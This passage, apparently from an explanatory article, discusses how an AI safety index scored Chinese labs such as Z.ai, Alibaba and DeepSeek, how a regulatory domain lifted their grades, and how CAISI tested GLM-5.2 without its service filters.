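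But that domain raises the Chinese labs' scores. Without it, and using the letter grades for the other five, Z.ai would fall from 0.88 to about 0.5, Alibaba from 0.87 to 0.6 and DeepSeek from 0.47 to 0.1. The institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. If anything, reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings owed more to their regulators than to their own efforts. xAI and Mistral also scored low, although they publish in English.

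The unpublished compulsory filings are unlikely to include many tests for biological weapons or loss of control, since no binding national rule requires them. Labs may run more tests than they publish, as DeepSeek reportedly has. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT also invited companies to safety assessments in June and July 2026 and planned to publish the results. Those assessments were too late for the summer index to count.

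Tests of the models themselves don't depend on what labs disclose, but CAISI, which ran these tests, is part of the American government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai applies to its online service, and compared it with American models whose filters were switched on. The comparison may understate how careful Z.ai is with its own customers, but it is a fair test of what anyone who downloads the model can do with it.
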